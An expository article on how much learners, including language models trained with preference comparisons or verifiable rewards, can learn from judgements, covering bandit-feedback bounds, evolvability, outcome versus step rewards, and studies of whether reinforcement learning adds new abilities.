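The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out. The resulting formula for people's choices contains the policy but no reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, uses this formula to fit the language model to the recorded choices. It is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less computation, but in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the data set. The model's new attempts receive no judgement, so it does not explore.

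In 2025 and 2026, comparisons were no longer the main source of reward for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Developers still use them for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. In many systems, a language model now does some or all of the judging. *Generative Reward Models*, for instance, trains one to write out its reasoning before picking the better answer.

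People may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it merely looks correct, and the reward model cannot distinguish these reasons. It also treats all the choices as noisy readings of a single scale. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the Bradley–Terry model scores the blunt answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points. The scores would be the same if each person were undecided and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. In the first case, it would be better to give different people different answers, but a single reward model scores the blunt one higher for everybody.

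## What a learner starting from nothing can learn from judgements

Suppose a lock has six dials with ten digits each, and only one of the million combinations opens it. A learner who has seen somebody open the lock needs one try, while a learner who finds out only whether it has opened needs about 500,000 on average. If a display also shows how many dials are correct, the second learner needs at most 55 tries, and about 29 on average. The learner sets every dial to 0, notes the count and turns the first dial to 1. If the count rises, 1 is right; if it falls, 0 was right; and if it stays the same, the learner tries the next digit. The learner then does the same for each of the other dials. Each dial takes at most nine turns, so the maximum, including the first try, is 1 + 6 × 9 = 55.

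The combination is the same in all three cases, but only some learners can tell when they are partly right. Even one intermediate signal helps a great deal. If the lock clicks when the first three dials are right, the learner finds those three in about 500 tries and the other three in about 500 more. Skinner's shaping works for the same reason, since the trainer rewards steps toward the full behaviour.

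### Checks on whole answers

Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, works out the exact limit on the chance of success for a learner that can only submit complete answers to a verifier. Until the verifier accepts an answer, every reply is the same rejection, so the learner has no reason to change its plan and could have listed its n checks in advance. It can also give one final answer without checking it, so its chance of success is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers.

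For the lock, this chance is (n + 1)/1,000,000. To guarantee finding the combination, a learner needs 999,999 checks, because if they all fail, the one combination left must be right. In general, a k-bit answer takes 2ᵏ − 1 checks to guarantee if all answers are equally likely, so each extra bit roughly doubles the number of checks.

The learner can do better if it knows something beforehand. If half of all owners set their six-digit lock to a date, a learner that first tries the 36,525 dates of one century has a 50% chance of opening the lock within that many tries, compared with under 4% for a learner that treats all combinations alike. Easier related tasks can also help. Finding a 20-bit answer can take up to 1,048,575 checks, but 1,023 are enough if those tasks reveal ten of the bits.

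Yueksel also asks whether a learner should finish the related tasks first, as in a school curriculum, or alternate between them and checks. If the verifier is reliable, the related tasks are fixed in advance and there is a firm limit on each kind of call, finishing them first never lowers the best possible chance of success, but it can take more calls on average. Suppose one answer is right 98% of the time and two others 1% each, and the learner may make only one check. A learner that checks the likely answer first needs a related task only 2% of the time, while one that starts with related tasks always needs at least one. If the verifier sometimes errs, finishing the related tasks first can also make mistakes more likely, because the verdict could have helped the learner choose the next related task.

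These limits concern the information available to a learner, which it may fail to use. Yueksel trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on problems of this type. With a fixed training budget, it used all the available information when the problem had 5 hidden dimensions and none when it had 11.

### What counts as learnable

A lock has one secret, but most tasks need a rule that works in many situations. Learning theorists describe such a task by a class, the set of rules that might be the right one. The learner knows the class but not which rule is right. A class is learnable if a single procedure can find a nearly correct rule with high probability, whichever rule in the class is right, using a reasonable amount of resources. "Reasonable" usually means that the resources needed grow as a polynomial in the size n of the problem, such as n², and not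 exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. Going from n = 20 to n = 40 multiplies n² by four and 2ⁿ by about a million. Sample complexity is the number of examples or attempts the learner needs.

Even a learner that starts without examples needs some limit on the rules it considers. Kaelbling's *Associative Reinforcement Learning* explains this for a learner that reads on/off sensors, chooses between two actions and receives only a reward. With 20 sensors there are 1,048,576 possible situations. A learner that treats each one separately has to try both actions in all of them, and what it learns in one situation does not help in any other.

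Kaelbling therefore considers only rules made up of short conditions, such as "take action 1 if sensors 1 and 2 are on, or if sensor 0 is off". If each condition mentions at most two of the 20 sensors, there are only 800 possible conditions. The learner can then generalise to situations it has never met, but it can no longer learn every possible rule.

### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

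Suppose a learner must assign each item to one of k categories. After each guess, a teacher either names the correct category or says only "right" or "wrong". Researchers call the second kind of reply bandit feedback. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, give the example of an advertiser who chooses which advertisement to show a user and learns only whether the user clicked. The price of bandit feedback is the number of mistakes a learner makes with it in the worst case, divided by the number it makes when the teacher names the correct category.

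If the items have nothing in common, a learner who is told the correct category after each guess makes at most one mistake per item, but with k categories, one who is told only that a guess is wrong may make k − 1. That number falls by about half on average if the learner guesses in random order.

When the items do follow a common rule, the learner can take a vote among candidate rules. Suppose it has a list of N rules, one of which is always right. For each item, it guesses the category that most of the remaining rules predict.

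- If the teacher names the correct category after a mistake, the learner keeps only the rules that predicted it. These are at most half of the rules, because the learner's wrong guess had at least as many votes. It therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes.
- If the teacher says only "wrong", the learner discards the rules that predicted its guess. These are at least 1/k of the rules, because the guess had the most votes among k categories. After M mistakes, at most N(1 − 1/k)ᴹ rules are left. The right rule is always among them, so M is at most k ln N.

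With 1,000 rules and ten categories, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes in the first case and 65 in the second.

This argument fails if there are infinitely many rules, so theorists replace log₂ N with the Littlestone dimension L. This is the number of mistakes that the best learner without random choices makes in the worst case when it hears the correct categories. Auer and Long (1999), in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*, showed that the price for such learners is at most of the order of k log k. Daniely and Halbertal prove a limit of 4kL ln k mistakes using a measure of the learner's remaining uncertainty. The measure starts at k²ᴸ and never falls below 1. Their learner chooses its guesses so that each mistake lowers the measure by at least a fraction 1/(2k). After M mistakes it is at most

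k²ᴸ · e^(−M/2k),

and this falls to 1 when M = 4kL ln k.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* that a learner that makes random choices can limit the increase in mistakes from bandit feedback to a factor of order k, and that no learner can do better for every class. Without random choices, an extra factor of log k is unavoidable for some classes. *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* contains the argument, and Geneson (2021) later repaired a false step in it in *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*. According to Daniely and Halbertal, if no rule in the class is perfect, the learner's excess mistakes over the best rule increase by a smaller factor, about √k.

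A factor of k is modest for ten categories but enormous if every complete answer counts as its own category. With pass/fail feedback, opening the lock is a single decision with a million categories. With the display that counts correct dials, the learner can treat it as six decisions with ten categories each, and ruling out nine digits on every dial takes 54 tries.

### What natural selection can reach

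Natural selection gives even less information than a judgement of each decision. An organism meets many situations during its life, and its survival depends on how well it does overall. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats evolution as learning from this overall performance and asks which behaviours it can reach without exponentially large populations or exponentially many generations.

In this model, a situation x is a list of n conditions, each on or off, such as whether a cell is making a particular protein. The ideal function f(x) is +1 or −1, whichever response is best in that situation. The organism's own rule r(x) also gives +1 or −1. If D(x) is how often situation x occurs, the organism's performance is

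Perf(r) = Σ D(x) f(x) r(x).

Performance is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0.8 if it is right 90% of the time and 0 if it is right half the time. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule, and each variant has a limited number of experiences. Selection favours variants with higher average performance on these experiences. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if, for every function in the class and from any starting rule, this process gets close to perfect performance in a polynomial number of generations with populations of polynomial size.

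Suppose the best response is +1 exactly when conditions 1 and 4 are both on, and all situations are equally common. An organism that responds to condition 2 alone has a performance of 0. A mutation that replaces condition 2 with condition 1 raises this to 0.5, because the organism is now right three quarters of the time. Adding condition 4 raises it to 1. Rules that require all of certain conditions to be on are called monotone conjunctions, and Valiant proved that they are evolvable when all situations are equally common. With n conditions, there are only about n² single changes to try at each step.

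Parity rules behave very differently, because the best response is +1 if an odd number of conditions in some unknown subset are on. If the subset is {1, 4} and the organism uses {1, 4, 7}, it is right half the time, because condition 7 reverses its response in half of all situations. Every wrong subset has a performance of 0, however close it is to the right one. With 20 conditions there are about a million subsets, so selection has the same problem as the learner with the pass/fail lock.

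Yet parity is easy to learn from individual cases. Each case with a known answer gives one equation about which conditions belong to the subset, and for 20 conditions, slightly more than 20 random cases are usually enough to identify the subset. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" on each case works just as well, because with only two possible responses, the verdict identifies the correct answer. Selection fails because it uses only the average over many cases.

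Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out the theorem. The learner never sees individual cases. In each query, it chooses any function φ(x) with values between −1 and 1 and asks for the average of φ(x)f(x), which measures how well φ agrees with the ideal function f. The reply is accurate to within a tolerance τ.

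The proof has two directions:

1. An organism's performance is itself an average of this kind. A learner with access to queries can therefore imitate evolution by asking about each variant.
2. For the other direction, Feldman designed an evolutionary process that imitates the learner. It first turns each question about the size of an average into yes-or-no questions about whether the average exceeds some threshold. As *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) explains, this multiplies the number of questions by at most the order of log(1/τ). Competition between variants then supplies the answers.

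*Evolution with Drifting Targets* shows that the equivalence still holds if the ideal function changes slowly, or if performance must never drop much.

The table shows how the main results divide up the classes. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, summarises the negative ones.

| Class | Example of a rule | Is it evolvable? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions | Respond if 1 and 4 are on | Yes, if all situations are equally common |
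| Monotone disjunctions | Respond if 1 or 4 is on | Yes, if all situations are equally common |
| Parities | Respond if an odd number of 1, 4 and 7 are on | No, even if all situations are equally common |
| Decision lists | If 3 is on, respond; otherwise, if 5 is on, don't; otherwise respond | No, if one process has to work however common each situation is |
| Linear separators | Respond if a weighted total exceeds a threshold | No, if one process has to work however common each situation is |

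For the last two classes, no single process can even do noticeably better than chance for every possible mix of situations, though a process may still succeed for particular mixes.

The positive results show that some complex mechanisms can evolve without any very unlikely event. They do not show that the mechanisms in real cells belong to these classes, or that their effects on survival add up as they do in the model. The negative results apply to whole classes, so a particular mechanism in one of those classes might still evolve. If a parity rule depends on just two of 20 conditions, for example, there are only 190 pairs to try.

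The model also assumes one fixed target, or one that drifts slowly. Valiant suggests that real evolution goes through a series of stages, each with a target that earlier stages and the environment have made reachable, but the theorem does not prove this. Picbreeder's Skull evolved in a similar way, as users kept its ancestors because they liked them in their own right. In a later note, Feldman and Valiant argue against looking for some extra power in evolution that learning lacks.

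Evolutionary algorithms on computers need not have the same limits. Valiant points out that they may choose mutations based on the current inputs, or act on differences in performance too small for a real population to detect. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) adds that researchers who evolve neural networks often score them on specific cases, which the model does not allow.

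### One score for many steps

A learner that has to take many steps may receive a score only for the final result, which can greatly increase the number of tries it needs. Consider a combination lock with d dials of ten digits each. If a judge comments on each dial, about 9d tries are enough to open the lock. If the judge reports only whether the lock opened, the learner needs about 10ᵈ/2 tries on average.

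Jia, Rakhlin and Xie reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). As Barzilai, Wolf and Basri describe it in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), learning from outcomes is in some settings harder than learning from feedback on the steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The gap for the lock is larger than any such factor, so those settings must exclude tasks like it. This leaves the question of what a task needs for outcome feedback to work.

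Barzilai and colleagues study a model that already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. A verifier checks only the final result, and training makes the choices in accepted attempts more likely. In one example, the prompt is the number 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the model then takes two steps, writing a 1 or a 2 at each. The verifier accepts only 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. Writing 1 twice therefore always succeeds, while writing 2 twice succeeds only when the prompt is 1, which is half the time.

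Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds only by writing 1 again, which has probability p. If it writes 2 first, it has to write 2 again and also needs the right prompt, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Barzilai and colleagues call the ratio of these two success rates the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = p / [(1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 − p).

This is greater than 1 only if p is greater than 1/3. If p starts at 0.4, 47% of accepted attempts begin with a 1, compared with 40% of all attempts, so training makes 1 more likely and the model ends up always succeeding. If p starts at 0.3, only 27% of accepted attempts begin with a 1, compared with 30% of all attempts, so training makes 1 less likely and the model ends up writing 2 twice and succeeding half the time.

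The second model's success rate rises from about 34% to 50% as it moves away from the correct method, so an improving score is not evidence that training is heading for the best solution. More attempts per update would not help, because Barzilai and colleagues prove the result for batches of unlimited size. A learner that tested all four pairs of numbers would soon find the best one, so the outcomes contain enough information, but this training rule does not use it.

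The same calculation works for any skill at any step. Let A mean that the model picks the skill at that step. The average push that training gives the skill is proportional to

P(A | accepted) − P(A) = P(A | accepted) · (1 − P(A)) · (1 − 1/ρ),

where ρ is the success rate when the model picks the skill, divided by the success rate when it doesn't. Training favours the skill if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1.

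Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model learns the correct sequence of S skills with high probability if, at every step, the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other skill has a ratio below 1, and this remains true as the model improves. The number of updates grows roughly as S², so a solution twice as long takes about four times as many. The number also rises as the advantage α shrinks, scaling as 1 + 1/α, and is higher if the model starts with a low probability of picking the correct skills.

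A task can meet this condition if each mistake lowers the chance of success without ruling it out. Suppose each wrong step halves the model's chance of reaching an accepted answer. The correct skill then doubles the success rate at every step, so α is 1 however long the solution is.

Parity fails in practice because α is tiny. Suppose the model reads d bits one by one and decides whether to include each of them, at first by chance. A wrong set of bits still gives the right final answer half the time. Including or leaving out one bit correctly therefore helps only if the other d − 1 choices are also correct, and the success rates are

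½ + ½ · (½)ᵈ⁻¹ after a correct choice, and

½ after a wrong one.

Their ratio is 1 + 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, so α is about 1 in 500,000 for 20 bits. Unlike the learner at the pass/fail lock, this model succeeds often, but its successes give almost no information about which choices were right. Solving equations from the individual verdicts would be much faster, as it would be with natural selection.

The S² result counts updates but leaves out rejected attempts. For each update, the model keeps trying until it has enough accepted attempts. In the example where each mistake halves the chance of success, a model that picks the correct skill half the time succeeds with probability 0.75ˢ, which is about 1 in 315 for 20 steps but about 1 in 3 trillion for 100 steps. A task can therefore be learnable in few updates even when the model is extremely unlikely to reach a first success. The theorem also takes the skills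 as given, so it covers how a model learns to combine skills but not how it could acquire a new one.

### Learning with a verifier and from its transcripts

A verifier that checks each step can make up for a weak learner. Someone who sets all the dials of a six-dial lock at random has one chance in a million of opening it. If a verifier checks each dial before the learner moves on, random guessing takes about ten tries per dial, or 60 in total. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for written solutions. If a generator, such as a language model, has at least some fixed chance of producing a correct next step, a system with a good verifier can build mostly correct solutions by rejecting bad steps and generating new ones. If too many attempts at a step fail, the system outputs "I don't know".

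The verifier also has to learn which steps are correct. Balcan and colleagues train it with corrections from an expert, and distinguish between accepting a wrong step and rejecting a correct one. Accepting a wrong step is usually worse, because the solution then builds on the error, while rejecting a correct one often requires only another attempt.

The number of corrections needed to learn a verifier depends on which mistakes the learner is allowed to make. If one of 1,000 candidate verifiers is right, a learner that follows the majority of candidates not yet ruled out makes at most 9 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong solution can make 999, for example if each candidate rejects a different single solution and accepts all others. It then has to reject each solution until the expert approves it. If it is allowed to accept one wrong solution, it can accept everything until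 the expert objects, and it makes only that one mistake.

Balcan and colleagues also compare two ways of training the verifier. It can imitate transcripts of an expert verifier working with the generator, or it can work with the generator itself while the expert corrects its decisions. They construct a case in which imitation is worse. In this case, when the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator often proposes one particular wrong step next. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the transcripts almost never contain that wrong step. The verifier trained on them sometimes does reject a correct step, and then it receives a proposal it has never seen. If it accepts unfamiliar steps, it accepts the wrong one, and if it rejects them, it also rejects many correct ones. A verifier that learns by interaction encounters the wrong step during training, and the expert corrects its decision.

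The size of the difference depends on the VC dimension d of the class of verifiers, which is the largest number of steps that the verifiers can mark as correct or wrong in every possible combination. With m transcripts, imitation has either a wrongful rejection rate that more transcripts do not reduce or a wrong acceptance rate of at least order d/m. Interaction lowers the wrong acceptance rate to about 1/m, with a wrongful rejection rate of about d/m. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, interaction has a wrong acceptance rate of 0.01% and a wrongful rejection rate of 1%. Imitation that keeps wrongful rejections low has a wrong acceptance rate of about 1%.

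This result is about learning to judge, and it does not show that a generator learns better from verdicts than from copying approved solutions. It also depends on a generator that responds badly when correct work is rejected, and Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work in which imitation matched interaction under certain assumptions when all errors counted equally. Interaction also requires somebody to judge the new attempts that arise during training. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a complete list of them can replace the expert, since a step is correct exactly when it continues one of the listed solutions.

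## Whether judgement adds abilities to a pretrained model

Researchers disagree about what rewards add to a language model that has already learned from human writing. Some argue that rewards only raise the probability of outputs the base model could already produce, which is known as sharpening. Others argue that rewards lead to solutions the base model would practically never produce.

The claim needs the word "practically" because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the base model could in principle write anything the trained model writes. A claim about new abilities therefore has to specify a number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100 attempts to nine in ten, it has sharpened an existing ability. But if the base model would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, nobody could obtain that solution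 by sampling from it.

Modest changes to single decisions can add up to a jump of that size. Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions and the base model already makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It then writes the whole solution about once in 100 trillion attempts. If training raises each decision to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Whether training has sharpened an existing ability or added a new one therefore depends on whether one looks at single decisions or whole solutions.

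### Coverage and the cost of learning

Coverage is the amount of probability that the base model already gives to successful attempts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

C = max π\*(y) / π₀(y),

where π₀ is the base model, π\* is the policy with the best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the base model, and the maximum is over all prompts and answers. A large C means poor coverage. If the best policy writes a certain proof 50% of the time and the base model writes it 0.05% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. Roughly speaking, C is the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

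Foster and colleagues separate two costs, the number of answers the judge has to evaluate and the number the model has to generate. Good coverage is not necessary to keep the first cost low, because an algorithm can choose informative answers to submit. But unless the judge evaluates a sizeable share of all possible answers, the number of generated answers in the worst case is at least of the order of

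min(C, e^(R/β)),

where R is the largest reward and β the strength of the penalty. The proof hides a single good answer. An algorithm can search for model settings that make this answer likely, which takes exponentially many tries in the number of settings, or it can draw about C answers from the base model.

The second term, e^(R/β), arises because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy can make an answer at most about 22,000 times as likely as before. An answer that the base model writes once in a million attempts would then reach at most about 2%. Foster and colleagues proved their results for a simplified class of models, which includes language models in which training changes only the last layer.

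In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining builds coverage as a side effect of learning to predict the next word. Coverage can also predict the success of later training better than the usual measure of prediction error can.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for writing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model that started at about 0.5%, never learned. Models learned quickly after being trained to produce the quotation more often, and failed to learn after being trained to avoid it.

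### Pass@k as a test

Researchers usually test the two claims with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If a base model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%. If training raises p to 0.3, pass@1 goes from 0.1% to 30%, although the base model was already more likely than not to solve the problem at k = 1,000.

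Pass@k can also reveal abilities lost in training. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

One weakness of the test is that a wrong argument can end in the right answer. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have p = 0.001 on every problem and therefore a pass@1,024 of 64%. Checking the reasoning by hand helps but is practical only for small samples. Guessing is less of a problem on programming tasks because a program has to pass all its tests.

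The choice of k matters too. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate that 256 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is below about 1.2%. A problem with p = 0.5% would go unsolved in 28% of such tests. A model that fails at k = 256 may therefore still be able to solve the problem, and on a small set of problems the result can change noticeably between runs.

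The chance of a verifier error also grows with k. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of 256 failures is 92%. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) found that his own scoring program had credited code on one benchmark without running the tests. He also scored the same saved answers with several scorers. In mathematics, five scorers each measured a gain in pass@32 of 28 to 33 percentage points from training. In programming, two language-model judges scored the base model above 95%, which left little room to measure any gain. For two training runs that differed only in their random seed, the weaker judge measured gains of 0.48 and 1.43 points, while the stronger one measured 0.71 for both.

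### Evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for sharpening. It compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

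Yue and colleagues also followed one training run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had not.

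Lucky answers do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of those left. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. One case was unclear, and five of the other six included at least one solution with sound reasoning. The trained model had at least one such solution for four out of six.

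In another test, the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones, which suggests that training had not introduced unfamiliar reasoning. But the test used only two problems, and it averaged unpredictability over all the words in a solution. In a 1,000-word solution, one decisive step with a probability of one in a million would raise that average by only about 1.4%, so the test could easily miss a single new idea.

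Demonstrations had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Unlike a verdict, a demonstration can show a model steps that it would almost never generate on its own.

Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. Random rewards carry no information about the task, so the gain must come from something already in the model. Clay and colleagues found that the effect depends on the training prompts. They attribute this to the model's most likely answers appearing most often and so receiving the most accidental rewards. This can help on a narrow set of mathematics problems where those answers are usually right, but training with random rewards on a broad mix of prompts made models worse.

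### Evidence for new abilities

By contrast, Fetanat reports that ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, found gains even with many attempts, including on some problems that the base model never solved within the number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues stopped training after 450 steps, when pass@256 was still falling, so their run does not show what much longer training would have done.

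Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains with a curriculum, meaning a planned choice of training problems. They repeated three steps three times:

1. Sample 256 attempts at each problem and sort the problems by how long the first success takes.
2. Train the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems just inside or just outside its reach.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but still produces some successes.

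Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The five base models left a total of 538 problems unsolved, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. Some of the 226 may have been solved by chance, since a base model would also solve a few of its unsolved problems on a second try. The total number of unsolved problems, which fell from 538 to 350, is a fairer measure because it also counts problems that the base models solved and the curriculum models did not.

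Each model also received between 60 and 103 worked solutions, so these gains did not come from judgement alone. Cai and colleagues did not test the worked solutions separately from the reward training, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Their starting scores also look low. Their Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while another study put the Qwen3-8B base model at 68.3% on four years of AIME problems. Differences in prompts or length limits could explain this gap, in which case part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers in the expected form. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three benchmarks, by 4.7 to 24.4 points, so it does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It did lower the Llama model's pass@256, by 10 to 18.2 points.

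In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Q, an unusual language used in finance. Each program earned credit for the share of tests it passed and a bonus for passing all of them. The model solved 0.0% of problems before training and 5.0% afterwards. Most of the improvement was in syntax, with the share of valid programs rising from 3.1% to 89.1%.

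The researchers then repeated the training with two solved examples added to half of the prompts at first, and reduced this share to zero by the end. The trained model solved 26.3% of problems without any examples in its prompts. The starting model had solved only 0.4% with examples, so the examples helped mainly by producing successes that training could reinforce. The researchers did not give the starting model hundreds of attempts per problem, so the experiment cannot show which of these solutions it could already have found.

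### A few decisions the base model would not make

Pass@k shows whether a model succeeds but not which changes led to the success. To look for those changes, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. At each token where the two models' first choices differed, they used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, the base model continued as usual. The two models disagreed at about 4% of tokens.

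| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% |

When the base model borrowed 4% of the tokens from the trained model, it recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model did. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points made it worse, so the benefit depended on both which token was chosen and where.

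Zhang and colleagues also sharpened the base model's distribution directly, by sampling whole answers with probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the model's own, which makes likely answers much likelier. This helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Training had therefore done more than make the base model's likely answers likelier, at least within the length limit of 8,192 tokens.

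With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. Zhang and colleagues say this does not establish that training created reasoning the base model lacked. A token that is not the base model's most likely may still be its second most likely, and 4% of a typical answer is about 250 tokens. As in the example with 20 decisions, many small changes in token probabilities can make a big difference to the whole answer.

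### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once "new" has a definition:

| Meaning of "new" | Findings |
|---|---|
| The base model gives the solution no probability at all | Practically nothing is new in this sense |
| The base model does not solve the problem in k attempts | Yue and colleagues found almost no such gains; ProRL found some; Cai and colleagues found many, with the help of worked solutions |
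| The trained model prefers a different next token | Zhang and colleagues found this at about 4% of tokens |
| The base model is extremely unlikely to write this particular solution | Pass@k cannot settle this, because the base model may solve the same problem in another way |

Researchers still disagree about whether rewards alone can train a model to solve problems it previously could not solve in a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues show that common training methods often fail to do this, while ProRL is evidence that they sometimes succeed. Both findings can be true because the studies used different models and lengths of training. The experiments by Yue, Cai and Zhang used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit for larger models or longer training.

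### AlphaZero and the matched opponent

Training on judgements alone can create abilities that were absent at the start. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without human games. It began with random play and improved by playing against itself. If a random player finds a good move one time in ten, it makes 40 good moves in a row once in 10⁴⁰ games. The untrained program would not have played at champion level in any realistic number of attempts.

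Self-play worked because the opponent improved along with the learner, so the two were always about equally strong. In a game without draws, equal players each win about half the time, whatever their level. Each result therefore gives the learner close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win-or-loss verdict. A beginner who played only against a world champion would lose every game and have no wins to learn from.

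A hard theorem does not become easier when the learner is weak, and a proof checker rejects an almost complete proof just as it rejects nonsense. A partly working program can pass some of its tests, but on a difficult task it may earn no credit until most of it works.

Yue and colleagues point to two further differences between language models and AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. First, there are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Second, language models start from pretraining, which makes sensible attempts likely. But pretraining also keeps the search close to familiar solutions, because most attempts that depart from them are nonsense and fail.

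### Curricula as a substitute

A curriculum is meant to give the learner problems of suitable difficulty, as an equal opponent does. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) shows that concentrating on problems the model still gets wrong can greatly reduce the computation needed when coverage is poor. Without a curriculum, the amount of text the model must generate grows with the number of training problems multiplied by the coverage coefficient. With one, the number of verifier calls grows with the coefficient plus a term for the required accuracy. If the coefficient is 1,000 and the other quantity is 100 in each case, the product is 100,000 and the sum is 1,100, ignoring constants. Even with a curriculum, the model needs some chance of solving complete problems.

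*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weakens this requirement by splitting long problems into short blocks. Suppose a calculation has 100 blocks and the base model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole calculation about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If a verifier checks each block in turn, the model needs only about two attempts per block, or 200 in total.

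The model also has to learn to work without these checks. If it gets each block wrong at most once in 400 attempts, it has at most a 25% chance of making an error anywhere in the 100 blocks. To reach this accuracy, the method trains further models on blocks that earlier ones got wrong and combines their answers by vote. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the base model then needs good coverage only of single blocks.

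Their proof assumes that every step follows the same rule, that the current result contains everything the next step needs, and that the verifier can check the result at any point. A long sum with a running total meets these conditions. Most mathematical proofs don't, because a checker can confirm that a line follows from the previous ones but not that it brings the theorem any closer. A person or another program has to find useful intermediate results first.

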